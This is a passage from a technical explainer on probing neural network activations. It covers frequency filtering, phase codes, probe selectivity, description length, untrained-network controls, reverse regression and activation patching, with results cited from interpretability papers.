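Four of the tokens have an activation of 0, and among these each signal is positive twice and negative twice. A probe given only one token's activation can therefore read either signal correctly at no more than six of the eight tokens. After filtering, the sign of the low band matches the slow signal at every token, and the sign of the high band matches the alternating signal at every token. The filtered values don't match the original signals exactly because neither signal is a single cosine wave. Each has 82% of its energy (the sum of its squared values) in one wave, k = 1 for the slow signal and k =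 7 for the alternating one, and the rest at other frequencies.

### Why filtering amounts to pooling

The filter is itself linear. For a text of a given length, the filtered activation at token n is a weighted sum of the activations at all tokens, with fixed weights K_nm. The probe's score is therefore

w · h̃ₙ + b = Σₘ K_nm (w · hₘ) + b

where hₘ is the original activation at token m and h̃ₙ is the filtered one at token n. The right side describes a linear probe that scores every token separately and then combines the scores. Any improvement over an ordinary linear probe comes from pooling evidence across positions, not from reading a nonlinear code.

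A linear probe with a separate weight for every coordinate at every position could compute the same scores. For 512 tokens with 768 coordinates each, it would need 393,216 weights per class to score one position. The filtered probe needs only 768 because it uses the same direction w at every position.

Pooling does not fully solve the opening problem. The high band is zero in texts that keep one sign, but in alternating texts it is positive or negative depending on the token and the starting sign. This is the same pattern as in the distance code, so the probe has to square the filtered value first.

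### Scores on an early language model

Tamkin and colleagues divided the frequencies into five bands and probed BERT, which reads a text in both directions. They tested three tasks:

- **Parts of speech.** The high band gave the best filtered score, but the unfiltered activations did better. Some slow information evidently helps, perhaps in lists of nouns or strings of numbers, where the part of speech stays the same over several tokens.
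- **Dialogue acts**, such as apologies and hedges in telephone conversations. The middle band did best, and about as well as the unfiltered activations, on which a probe reached 41.8%.
- **Topics** of messages from 20 internet newsgroups. The low band did best, and far better than the unfiltered activations.

*Spectral Probing* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) repeated the experiments on parts of speech and topics and added a filter that learns how much of each frequency to keep. The filter has 512 weights between 0 and 1, one for each frequency, trained together with the linear probe. Shorter texts have fewer frequencies, so the method averages neighbouring weights to match. The table gives the accuracies.

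| Frequencies kept | k, for 512 tokens | Period in tokens | Parts of speech | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (unfiltered) | 0–511 | all | 95.8% | 41.3% |
| High | 130–511 | 2–8 | 90.6% | 5.6% |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 8–30 | 48.6% | 5.6% |
| Mid | 9–33 | 31–114 | 26.2% | 5.6% |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 128–512 | 21.8% | 18.4% |
| Low | 0–1 | 1,024 or more | 21.9% | 71.2% |
| Learned weights | 0–511 | all | 95.9% | 72.1% |

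The periods follow from the DCT formula. Tamkin and colleagues list periods about four times shorter. Their range for the high band, 1 to 2 tokens, cannot be right because a wave sampled once per token takes at least two tokens to repeat. Their band labels, from "word" to "document", are therefore only a rough guide.

The low band keeps only the average over the text and one wave that makes half a cycle, so every token receives nearly the same summary of the whole document. That explains the rise from 41.3% to 71.2% on topics, because the unfiltered probe had to predict the topic from one token at a time, including tokens such as "the". A probe on the plain average of all tokens would be a more informative baseline. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues note that their results explain why such averages work well for whole-text tasks, but they compare their filter only with single tokens and fixed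 bands.

They also applied the learned filter to seven tasks in six languages, using a multilingual version of BERT. In tasks where each word has its own label, such as identifying parts of speech or names, accuracy rose by at most 0.7 points on average. As one would expect from pooling, the gains were larger where one label covers the whole text: 4.2 points for judging answers to questions, 6.9 for sentiment, 10.1 for product categories and 12.2 for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

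Tamkin and colleagues also built the filters into BERT. They divided its final activations into five groups of coordinates, restricted each group to one frequency band and trained the model further to predict masked words. Linear probes then identified topics with 51.0% accuracy, compared with 32.2% for a BERT with the same extra training but no filters. Accuracy rose from 47.1% to 54.0% on dialogue acts and fell from 95.9% to 94.4% on parts of speech. They interpret these results as the model learning to represent information at several scales. Part of the gain on topics may again come from pooling, because the filters mix information from the whole text at the last step, which the comparison model does not do.

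### What researchers have tested on current language models

Labelled spectral probing of this kind seems to have been applied mostly to BERT and its multilingual version. Current language models mostly process text from left to right, which complicates the method. A filter over the whole text adds information from later tokens to each token's activation, although the model had not yet processed those tokens when it computed that activation. A filter restricted to earlier tokens, such as a running average, would avoid this. In *Towards Signal Processing In Large Language Models*, Verma and Pilanci (2024) built learned filters across tokens into GPT-like models, but to improve next-token prediction rather than to probe for a property.

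Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, measured frequencies without training a probe. They gave Llama-3.2-3B sequences of numbers ranging from constant to chaotic, and treated the tokens as points in a network linked by attention. High frequency then means that activations differ sharply between tokens with strong attention links, even if those tokens are far apart in the text. Simple sequences produced smoother activations than chaotic ones, and the difference became clearer as the sequences grew longer. The broad pattern also held in Phi-4 and SmolLM3. These measurements show how activations vary, but not which properties a linear probe could read from a given frequency band.

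*FourierSampler* (2026) measures frequencies along the text in diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right. In mathematical answers, the prose that guides the argument was mostly low-frequency, while formulas accounted for most of the high-frequency energy. The method uses this difference to steer generation. The finding fits the idea that low-frequency signals carry broad content, but this study also didn't use a probe for a labelled property.

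Sparse autoencoders offer another way to look for slow and fast signals. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that standard sparse autoencoders can miss structure that builds up over a text, because they implicitly assume that describing an activation takes the same number of features at every position. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes features that change smoothly within a passage and switch when a new passage begins. In a biology question, some activations also rose and fell with each multiple-choice option.

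Smoothness across tokens can come from the autoencoder itself. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each feature a learned timescale over which it accumulates activity. On a measure of how much features jump between neighbouring tokens, the slowest features in the Pythia model scored 0.206 before accumulation and 0.047 after it. Before accumulation, they were less smooth than the features of ordinary autoencoders. The autoencoder therefore produced the smoothness by combining activity across tokens, much as a low-pass filter does.

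(Some papers take frequencies across a model's layers instead. *LLM Hallucination Detection* (2025) and *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) both do this, and their spectra show how processing changes with depth, not how activations vary along a text.)

### Spatial frequencies in images

For images, Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, tested whether linear probes can read from vision models how much of a picture is broad shading and how much is fine detail. They converted 10,000 images from each of two datasets to greyscale, computed their Fourier spectra and divided the spatial frequencies into 12 bands. The target for each band was its share of the image's total energy, excluding average brightness. They trained a separate ridge regression for each band and measured the correlation between predicted and true shares on held-out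 images.

The models were two sizes of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. All three cut an image into patches and process them as tokens. The table gives the average correlation over the 12 bands for images from the ImageNet dataset.

| Stage | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial patch vectors, averaged | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
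| Middle layer | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Last layer | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Final output | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The probes did best in the middle of every model, although four stages are too few to locate the peak precisely. A probe could partly guess the spectrum from the image's subject, since a forest has more fine detail than a clear sky, but this is unlikely to be the main explanation for the scores. Information about the subject should be at least as readable in the last layer, where the scores are lower.

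Kitessa and Zhao attribute the low initial scores to the small size of the patches. The form of the target probably also contributes. The initial patch vectors and their average are weighted sums of pixel values plus constants, whereas the energy in a band is a sum of squares. A linear probe at that stage cannot compute squares, so it has to rely on indirect correlations. Later layers can compute them, so their higher scores don't necessarily mean that they contain more information about the image.

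CLIP's last step multiplies the activation by a matrix that shortens it, from 1,024 numbers to 768 in the larger model. Random matrices of the same shape lowered the probe scores about as much, so the loss in each frequency band was not specific to the learned matrix. DINOv2 outputs a single summary token. In every frequency band, probes scored lower on this token than on the average of the patches, and the relative loss was greatest at low to middle frequencies.

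### Memories held in the phase of an oscillation

Pooling over time can also destroy a signal. In a *phase code*, for example, a network's activity keeps oscillating, and the timing of that oscillation relative to a reference encodes the memory.

Pals, Macke and Barak (2024), in *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles*, trained recurrent networks of 512 units to store which of two brief stimuli they had received. The networks also received a reference oscillation taken from recordings of rats' brains. After one stimulus, the correct output was an oscillation roughly in step with the reference. After the other, it was the same oscillation shifted by half a cycle.

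In an idealised version, the reference has phase θ, which increases steadily with time, and the activity is

(cos θ, sin θ) for memory A

(−cos θ, −sin θ) for memory B

Both memories trace the same circle. At θ = 0, A is at (1, 0) and B is at (−1, 0), so a linear probe trained only at that phase always tells them apart correctly there. Half a cycle later, A and B have swapped positions, so the probe is always wrong.

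Choosing a fixed time after the stimulus doesn't help if the reference starts at a random phase, as it did in these experiments. Activity at that time is spread over the whole circle for both memories, so no probe given only these two coordinates can do better than chance. Averaging over a full cycle gives zero for both memories, so the low-pass filter that helped with topics would erase the difference.

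With the reference phase as an extra input, the memory is easy to recover. If x and y are the two coordinates, then

x cos θ + y sin θ

equals +1 for A and −1 for B at every moment. This is a sum of products, so a quadratic probe can compute it if its input includes cos θ and sin θ. An investigator can also sample the activity once per cycle, always at the same reference phase, and use an ordinary linear probe.

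Pals and colleagues found this structure in trained networks. The two memories followed overlapping cycles in the plane that described the networks' internal dynamics, and the cycles separated only when the researchers added the reference phase as a third dimension. When they sampled the activity once per cycle, it settled at one of two stable points.

Other networks trained on the same task used a *rate code*, in which the average activity of individual units differed between the two memories. Their cycles lay in separate parts of the plane, so telling them apart required no reference phase. Which code appeared depended on the training setup and the starting weights, so an investigator cannot know from the task alone whether to average over time or track the phase.

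Networks can also learn oscillating solutions to tasks that have no rhythm. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) reports cycles in networks trained on memory tasks with no periodic component. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), some networks stored a running sum as the phase of an oscillation. Each incoming number shifted the phase by a nearly constant amount, regardless of its current value, so the accumulated shift gave the remainder.

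Phase can vary with a property without following the order of that property's values. One theory of sequence memory holds that neurons represent the first, second and third items at successive phases of a brain rhythm. *Phase of firing does not reflect temporal order in sequence memory* examines this theory in humans and trained recurrent networks. In the networks, phase varied with an item's position in the sequence but did not follow the order of the items. A probe that assumes phase follows item order could therefore fail on such a network, while one that learns a separate phase for each position could succeed.

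## Separating what the network encodes from what the probe has learned

Quadratic and MLP probes can read codes that a linear probe misses, but they can also compute a property that the network itself never computed. Suppose the first layer of a language model encodes only the two numbers in a sum such as 375 + 248. A flexible enough probe, trained on enough sums, can learn to add them and predict the answer from that layer. The activations only need to preserve the two numbers, and even those of a network with random weights often do. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

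### Present information and usable information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), treat probing as a way to estimate *mutual information*. This is the number of bits by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about a property T. The network computes R from its input S, so the data processing inequality applies:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

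If no two sentences produce the same activation at a given layer, the activation determines the sentence, so that layer holds exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. The same is true of an untrained network, as long as its random weights give different sentences different activations.

On this view, there is no reason to prefer simple probes. A probe assigns a probability q to each value of T, and its average loss on new data can't fall below the true remaining uncertainty. Therefore

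I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − average of −log₂ q(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T before anyone looks at the activation. A more accurate probe brings the right side closer to the true value, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex.

The usual reply is that the interesting quantity is the information a limited reader can use. Xu and colleagues gave this idea a formal definition in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020). Choose a family V of prediction rules, such as all logistic regressions, and let

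H_V(T | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(T | R) over all rules f in V

H_V(T) = the same, over rules that ignore R

The *usable information* is the difference:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

This equals the mutual information if V contains every possible rule, but it can be much lower if V is a smaller family, as with the ring of ten digits in the first section.

| Target | Mutual information | Usable by logistic regression | Usable by a polynomial of degree five |
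|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit, as one of ten classes | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Whether the last digit is below 5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Whether the number is odd or even | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The zero arises because odd and even digits have the same average activation. The logistic regression with the lowest loss therefore gives every digit a probability of one half, even though a linear boundary chosen only for accuracy classifies 60% of the digits correctly.

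Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network processes its input. If the next layer computed 16x⁵ − 20x³ + 5x, the information about odd and even that a logistic regression could use would rise from 0 bits to 1, without any new information entering the network. Alain and Bengio's linear probes improved with depth for the same reason.

Pimentel and colleagues are right about whether information is present, but their argument also implies that it is present so often that we learn little from finding it. Usable information is closer to what most investigators want to know. However, its definition assumes that we have found the best rule in V, whereas a real probe learns from a limited number of examples and may just memorise them.

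### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how well a probe can memorise. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the two steps for parts of speech. The investigator first gives each distinct word a random tag, then relabels the whole text accordingly, so that "walk" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. The network has no reason to encode these tags, so a probe that predicts them has presumably learned them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the *selectivity*:

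selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that adds a trained prompt to the language model. The probe's accuracy was about 94.3% on real parts of speech and 74.5% on random ones, so its selectivity was 19.8 points.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes and about as accurate at predicting parts of speech. On the harder task of predicting which words depend on each other, MLP probes were more accurate. Changing the design of the MLP probes could make them more selective with a small loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain an MLP probe, often didn't help.

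On the ring of ten digits, a polynomial of degree five can reproduce any labelling of the ten points. It separates odd from even digits with 100% accuracy, but it does the same for any random division, so its selectivity is zero. A digit's position on the ring still determines whether it is odd. Zero selectivity means only that this division is no easier to read than an arbitrary one, which is correct because the ring's layout doesn't group the odd digits together. A linear probe also identifies the digits below 5 with 100% accuracy, but it can separate only 10 of the 252 possible choices of five digits without error.

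Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for new words. A control task therefore tests memory and may not detect a probe that does its own computation. For instance, a small probe that multiplies two signals may be bad at memorising random tags, yet still do a multiplication that the network didn't do, as Nanda suspects happened in Othello-GPT.

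*Probing via Prompting* objects to control tasks for a different reason. A probe's score on random tags depends partly on the network, because activations usually encode which word the model is reading, and some make the word easier to recover than others. In that paper, the prompt-based probe ranked as the least selective on control tasks, although another comparison had suggested the opposite.

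A control can also be designed to test for a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Copies from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved the link between position and label but removed any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

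### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of training data. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov take this difference into account. Suppose a sender has the activations and their labels, while a receiver has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, using as few bits as possible:

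1. For the first block, of t₁ labels with K possible values, nothing is known yet, so each label costs log₂ K bits.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The probe predicts the next block. A label to which it gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so good predictions make the message shorter.
4. Both sides retrain the probe on the longer list and continue.

The total number of bits is the *description length*. The following invented example has 1,600 words and 16 possible tags, so each tag takes 4 bits to encode without a probe.

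| Words | Bits per tag, network A | Bits per tag, network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 4 | 4 |
| 101–200 | 1 | 3 |
| 201–400 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 401–800 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **880** | **1,660** |

The probes predict the labels in the last block equally well, so a final test score might not distinguish the networks. But the labels take almost twice as many bits to encode with network B, because its probe needed far more examples to predict them well. Random control tags take even more bits, since a probe can't predict a word's tag until that word has appeared.

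Voita and Titov tested the method on an MLP probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. They argue that description length, unlike selectivity, doesn't require investigators to tune the probe first. That removes one arbitrary choice, but description length still depends on the type of probe, how it learns and the size of the blocks, so two description lengths are comparable only when all of these are the same.

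### Untrained networks

Unlike the other two checks, the comparison with an untrained copy directly tests whether training made a property easier to read. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* made this comparison for DVA-PFN, a small network that learns to continue a curve from example points. The researchers gave it sine waves and probed its activations for their frequency. They also gave it mixtures of two waves and probed for the first wave's weight.

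| Target | Network | Linear probe's R² | MLP probe's R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Trained | 0.998 | at least 0.99 |
| Frequency | Untrained | 0.18 | at least 0.99 |
| Weight of the first wave | Trained | 0.997 | at least 0.99 |
| Weight of the first wave | Untrained | 0.64 | at least 0.99 |

The MLP probe can't distinguish the trained network from the untrained one. Random weights preserved enough of the wave for the probe's three hidden layers to compute the frequency, so its score on the trained network is no evidence that the network learned anything about frequency during training. The linear probe's scores are evidence that the network did, although for the mixture they start from a baseline of 0.64.

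The probes were tested on waves they had not seen, so the MLP probe succeeded by learning a computation that worked on new waves, not by memorising its training examples. Only the comparison with an untrained network showed that the probe could do this without the network being trained.

A second experiment makes the linear result more convincing by ruling out that the networks had simply learned to recognise waves from their training data. It trained five small networks only on step-shaped functions, which contain no waves. A linear probe then recovered the frequency of new sine waves with an average R² of 0.951, compared with 0.089 before training, and the score rose steadily during training.

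In Othello-GPT, by contrast, an MLP probe did hardly better than a linear one on the untrained network. How much a probe can learn on its own depends on how hard the property is to compute from the input. A wave's frequency was easy enough for an MLP probe to learn from a couple of thousand examples, while the Othello board was too hard for Li and colleagues' probes. An investigator therefore has to run the untrained control for each property and each probe, even if the same type of probe passed elsewhere.

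A badly tuned baseline can also make training look more important than it is. When Kutluozen and colleagues probed the vision model DINOv3 for the positions of people and animals in drawings, the untrained network had an average R² of 0.33 with a fixed ridge penalty. Choosing the penalty separately by cross-validation raised this to 0.66. The fixed penalty had lowered the untrained network's score more than the trained network's, because the untrained network's activations varied less.

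### Values the probe has not seen

Suppose an investigator has 50 sentences for each number from 0 to 99 and splits the sentences at random. Almost every number will appear in both the training and test data. A probe that has only memorised a label for each number can then score nearly 100%, even if those labels were assigned at random. If the investigator instead holds out every sentence for some numbers, such a probe will score at chance on them.

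On the ring of ten digits, a degree-five polynomial fitted to the odd and even labels of nine digits can match all nine and still give the tenth either label. A linear probe for "below 5" is more constrained. If it classifies every digit other than 2 correctly, it must also classify 2 correctly, because a straight cut that separates 1 and 3 from the digits 5 to 9 leaves 2 on the same side as 1 and 3. The same argument works for 1, 3, 6, 7 and 8, but not for 0, 4, 5 and 9, which are next to a border between the two classes.

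Kadlčík and colleagues' sinusoidal probe passed this test. But as the sine waves showed, a probe that has learned to compute the property will also succeed on unseen values, so passing does not by itself show that the network encodes the property.

Testing a probe on a different kind of input is often harder than testing it on values left out of training. Kutluozen and colleagues drew the same scenes in two styles and trained linear probes on one style at a time. In DINOv3, the average correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. In the untrained network, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The directions that encode position therefore carry over in part, but the scale does not. Without a correction for scale, R² across styles fell as low as −58.8. With one, it was 0.16 for probes trained on one style and 0.31 for probes trained on the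 other.

Sentences built from shared templates need similar care, because the probe may learn the templates. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, kept each template entirely in either the training or the test data when they probed language models for gender, race, religion and age. A random split would have raised their AUC by at most 0.011, because every demographic word appeared in every template. The problem could be much larger in less balanced data, and comparing the AUC under both splits is an easy way to measure it.

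### Why linear probes need checks too

A linear probe can't multiply or square its inputs, but a network with random weights can do this before the probe is applied. A wide enough layer contains so many different curved functions of the input that some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth property. This is how a linear probe could score almost perfectly on Kutluozen and colleagues' simulated, untrained networks once the networks had about 100 hidden units.

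Their reversed regression, which tells trained and untrained networks apart, predicts the activation h from the property z:

reverse R² = 1 − (average of ‖h − Wz − μ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean of h‖²)

The usual forward R² measures how well the activations predict the property. The reverse R² measures how much of the activations' variation a linear function of the property explains. The results below are for networks with 1,024 hidden units.

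| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | near 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.784 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.994 |

Weight decay penalizes large weights. Reading a property that causes only small changes in the activations requires large weights, so the penalty pushes training to encode the property in large changes. After training with weight decay, two directions held 99.6% of the variance.

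Real networks fall between these cases. For the positions in the drawings, DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.18, compared with 0.02 before training. An intermediate value is hard to interpret alone, because a few properties can't fully explain activations that vary in hundreds of directions. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore calculate the maximum reverse R² for r independent properties, which is the share of variance in the r leading principal components. In one of the two drawing styles, the twelve positions could have accounted for at most 61% of the variance and accounted for 21%, about a third of the maximum. The untrained network reached 5% of its maximum.

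A low reverse R² is not necessarily a fault. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models had higher forward scores but lower reverse scores (0.169 for the largest, 0.257 for the smallest), presumably because they represent more things besides position. On two of the three standard image benchmarks, training lowered the reverse R². Reverse R² measures how prominent a property is in the activations, which only sometimes reflects how much the network has learned about it.

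Kutluozen and colleagues also acknowledge that a property encoded faithfully on a curve gets a low reverse R². The ring encodes only the last digit, but predicting the activations from that digit as a number from 0 to 9 gives a reverse R² of only 0.32. Predicting them from the sine and cosine of the digit's angle gives 1.

Linear probes can also find patterns in noise. With activations of 768 coordinates and 300 examples, Hai and Li estimated the distance between two classes that did not differ. The simplest estimate was 3.24, while one that compared separate halves of the data gave 0.50. Repeating cross-validation doesn't remove the problem. When they split the same noise in five ways and treated the results as independent, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate had a rate of 22% to 37%.

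### Comparing properties by how well they predict activations

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) uses the reversed regression to compare several properties at once. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary linear probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in difficulty and their scores have no common scale, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean the speaker matters more to the representation.

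The *encoding probe* of Shen and colleagues predicts the activations from all the properties together, then leaves out one group at a time. The increase in unexplained variance (1 − R²) measures what that group adds beyond the others. This also helps with properties that tend to occur together. For example, an ordinary probe may appear to read a word's grammatical category when it actually recognises the word and infers the category. If leaving out the category but keeping word identity makes the encoding probe's prediction no worse, the category adds nothing beyond the other properties. Shen and colleagues found that grammatical and word features contributed independently, while the speaker's contribution varied strongly with the model's training task.

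A degree-five polynomial probe perfectly distinguishes odd digits from even ones on the ring, but an encoding probe would show that parity predicts none of the variance in the activations. Adding parity to a regression that already includes the sine and cosine of the digit would not improve the fit. The ring therefore encodes the digit, and the polynomial probe computes parity from it.

Encoding probes are limited too, because they give little weight to a property that causes only small changes in the activations, even though the network could still use that property.

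### The price of flexibility

A flexible probe has more to learn from the same data, and Hai and Li measured how much this hurt performance with 300 sentences. They trained probes on representations from six language models to distinguish, for example, sentences about men from sentences about women. In some tests, only 10% or 30% of the sentences mentioned the attribute, and the rest had random labels. Across the six models and four attributes, this made 72 comparisons.

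The comparison covered three types of probe, including a kernel probe, which classifies an activation by its similarity to the training examples, and an MLP probe with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Median change in AUC from linear | Comparisons with a gain above 0.005 | Attribute detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | – | – | 69 of 72 |
| Kernel | −0.068 | 0 | 46 of 72 |
| MLP | −0.015 | 4 | 53 of 72 |

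The largest gain for an MLP probe was 0.035. An investigator using only the kernel probe would have missed the attribute in about a third of the comparisons, even though it was present.

These figures show how much performance flexible probes lose when they have little to gain over linear ones. The sentences contained explicit words such as "man" and "woman", which a linear probe detects almost perfectly when every sentence has one. When only 30% do, the other labels are random, so no probe can be expected to exceed an AUC of about 0.755, and linear probes already reached 0.67 to 0.73. For the country feature in BlueDot's puzzle network, by contrast, a quadratic probe on only eight directions gained almost 0.5 in AUC, far more than the median losses here.

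### Choosing how flexible the probe should be

How flexible a probe should be depends on the question. To find out whether activations contain any information about a property, such as a speaker's identity in a privacy check, an investigator should use the most accurate probe the data can support. It doesn't matter how much of the computation the probe performs, because an attacker could train the same probe.

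To find out what form a property takes in the network, it is better to start with a linear probe and add flexibility in small steps, for instance by moving up the hierarchy of polynomial probes. A step is worth keeping only if it improves predictions for unseen values, and does so much more on the trained network than on the untrained one. Where labels belong to recurring items such as words, the gain should also be larger than on a control task. Both probes need tuning at each step. Trying a different target takes less work than adding flexibility, so it is worth doing first.

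For the sine waves, this rule favors the linear probe. Switching to an MLP probe raised R² by at least 0.81 on the untrained network and by almost nothing on the trained one. For Othello-GPT, the MLP probe passes the comparison with the untrained network, but changing the probe's target later made it unnecessary. Passing these checks supports a claim about how the network encodes a property, but interventions are needed to test whether the network uses that encoding.

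## Testing whether the network uses the code

An intervention can test whether later layers use a code. If they read a number's last digit from a circle, moving the activation from the point for 2 to the point for 7 should change the output as changing the digit in the prompt would. With a transformed code, the investigator must choose which directions of the activation to change and where to move it, and a bad choice of either can give a misleading result.

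### Removing, replacing and moving a value

Suppose the columns of P are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the part of the activation under test, such as the plane of a circle. PPᵀh is then the part of the activation h that lies in that plane. Two common interventions are

ablation: h′ = h − PPᵀ(h − h̄)

patching: h′ = h + PPᵀ(h̃ − h)

where h̄ is the average activation and h̃ comes from a *donor*, another prompt with a different value. Ablation removes what distinguishes one value from the others, and patching inserts the donor's value.

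Mean ablation moves the point to the centre of the ring of ten digits, where no digit lies. If the network's answers then get worse, the cause may be the loss of the digit or an activation unlike any in training. Patching the whole plane from another prompt avoids this problem within the plane, because that prompt's point also lies on the ring. The rest of the activation still comes from the original prompt, so the two parts can conflict if the network also stores the digit elsewhere.

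*Steering* adds the same vector to every activation. This suits a code on a straight line, where a step has the same meaning everywhere. On the ring, the vector (−2, 0) moves 0 to the point for 5. Adding it to 2, which should give 7, produces a point almost twice as far from the centre as any digit and closest in angle to 4. Adding it to 5, which should give 0, triples the distance from the centre and leaves the digit unchanged. Halving the vector doesn't help, since it then moves 0 to the centre.

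To stay on a curve, the size and direction of the step have to depend on the current value. If g(v) is the fitted point for the value v, then

h′ = h + g(v′) − g(v)

moves the activation from v to v′ and leaves everything else as it was. On the ring, this amounts to a rotation of 36 degrees per digit. When Engels and colleagues edited the circles for days and months, Mistral's answers depended mainly on the angle. In a code like that, a wrong distance from the centre may do little harm, but a wrong angle gives a wrong answer.

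Patching can also change the output through a route that the network does not normally use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, u and v. The property sets u to +1 or −1, but later layers read only v, which is zero for every ordinary input. A probe along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 reads the property perfectly. Patching the component along that diagonal from a donor with u = 1 into an activation with u = −1 gives (0, 1). The output changes because v is no longer zero, although the network never used u. Makelov and colleagues described this kind of illusion. Patching both coordinates would expose the illusion here, because the output would stay the same.

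### The number helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested a periodic code for numbers by patching the fitted curve itself into the network. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time.

After GPT-J's first layer, the Fourier spectrum of the activations had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component also rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. They therefore fitted a helix, in which the activation for the number a is

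h_a = C · B(a)

B(a) = (a, and cos 2πa/T and sin 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100)

Linear regression gives the matrix C. B(a) has nine entries, but only eight matter because the sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number. The choice of 100 as a period was based partly on the spectrum and partly on the assumption that a model would follow our base-10 system.

The patching experiment has four steps:

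1. Run the model on a sum such as 23 + 45 and store the activation at the token 23.
2. Run it on a sum with a different first number, such as 61 + 45, and record the score it gives to 68, the answer to the first sum.
3. Run the second sum again, but replace the activation at 61 with the helix's prediction for 23.
4. Measure how much the score of 68 rises.

The researchers averaged this rise over 100 pairs of prompts and compared the helix with other fits of about the same size. One kept the first nine principal components of the real activation, another used the circles without the straight line, and a third was a polynomial in a up to a⁹. The table gives the rise at the best layer of GPT-J.

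| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

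On addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the real activation, and the polynomial only 37%. A polynomial of this degree can follow the steady rise but not a wave that repeats ten times between 0 and 99, so the repeating part matters. The nine principal components are a more demanding comparison because no other nine directions capture more of the variance. The helix still does better on addition, so it must preserve more of what later layers use to add. The principal components do better on three of the other tasks, which suggests that the activations contain further structure that the helix misses.

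Several checks support the result for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, and leaving some numbers out of the fit made no meaningful difference. Ablating the helix's directions hurt the model's performance about as much as ablating the entire activation at that token.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers convert it into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this process as the *Clock* algorithm, which adds numbers by adding angles and which Nanda and colleagues found in a modular-addition network. But they could not isolate the step in which the model would multiply sines and cosines, and the helix for a + b had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.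 Their interventions are strong evidence that GPT-J uses a helix to add, but weaker evidence that it uses trigonometry to do so.

### Two ways to add on one circle

The missing step matters because a network can add on a circle without rotating anything. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks similar to those of Nanda and colleagues and found that many preferred a different method, which they called the *Pizza* algorithm. It starts from the midpoint between the two inputs' points on the circle:

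½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

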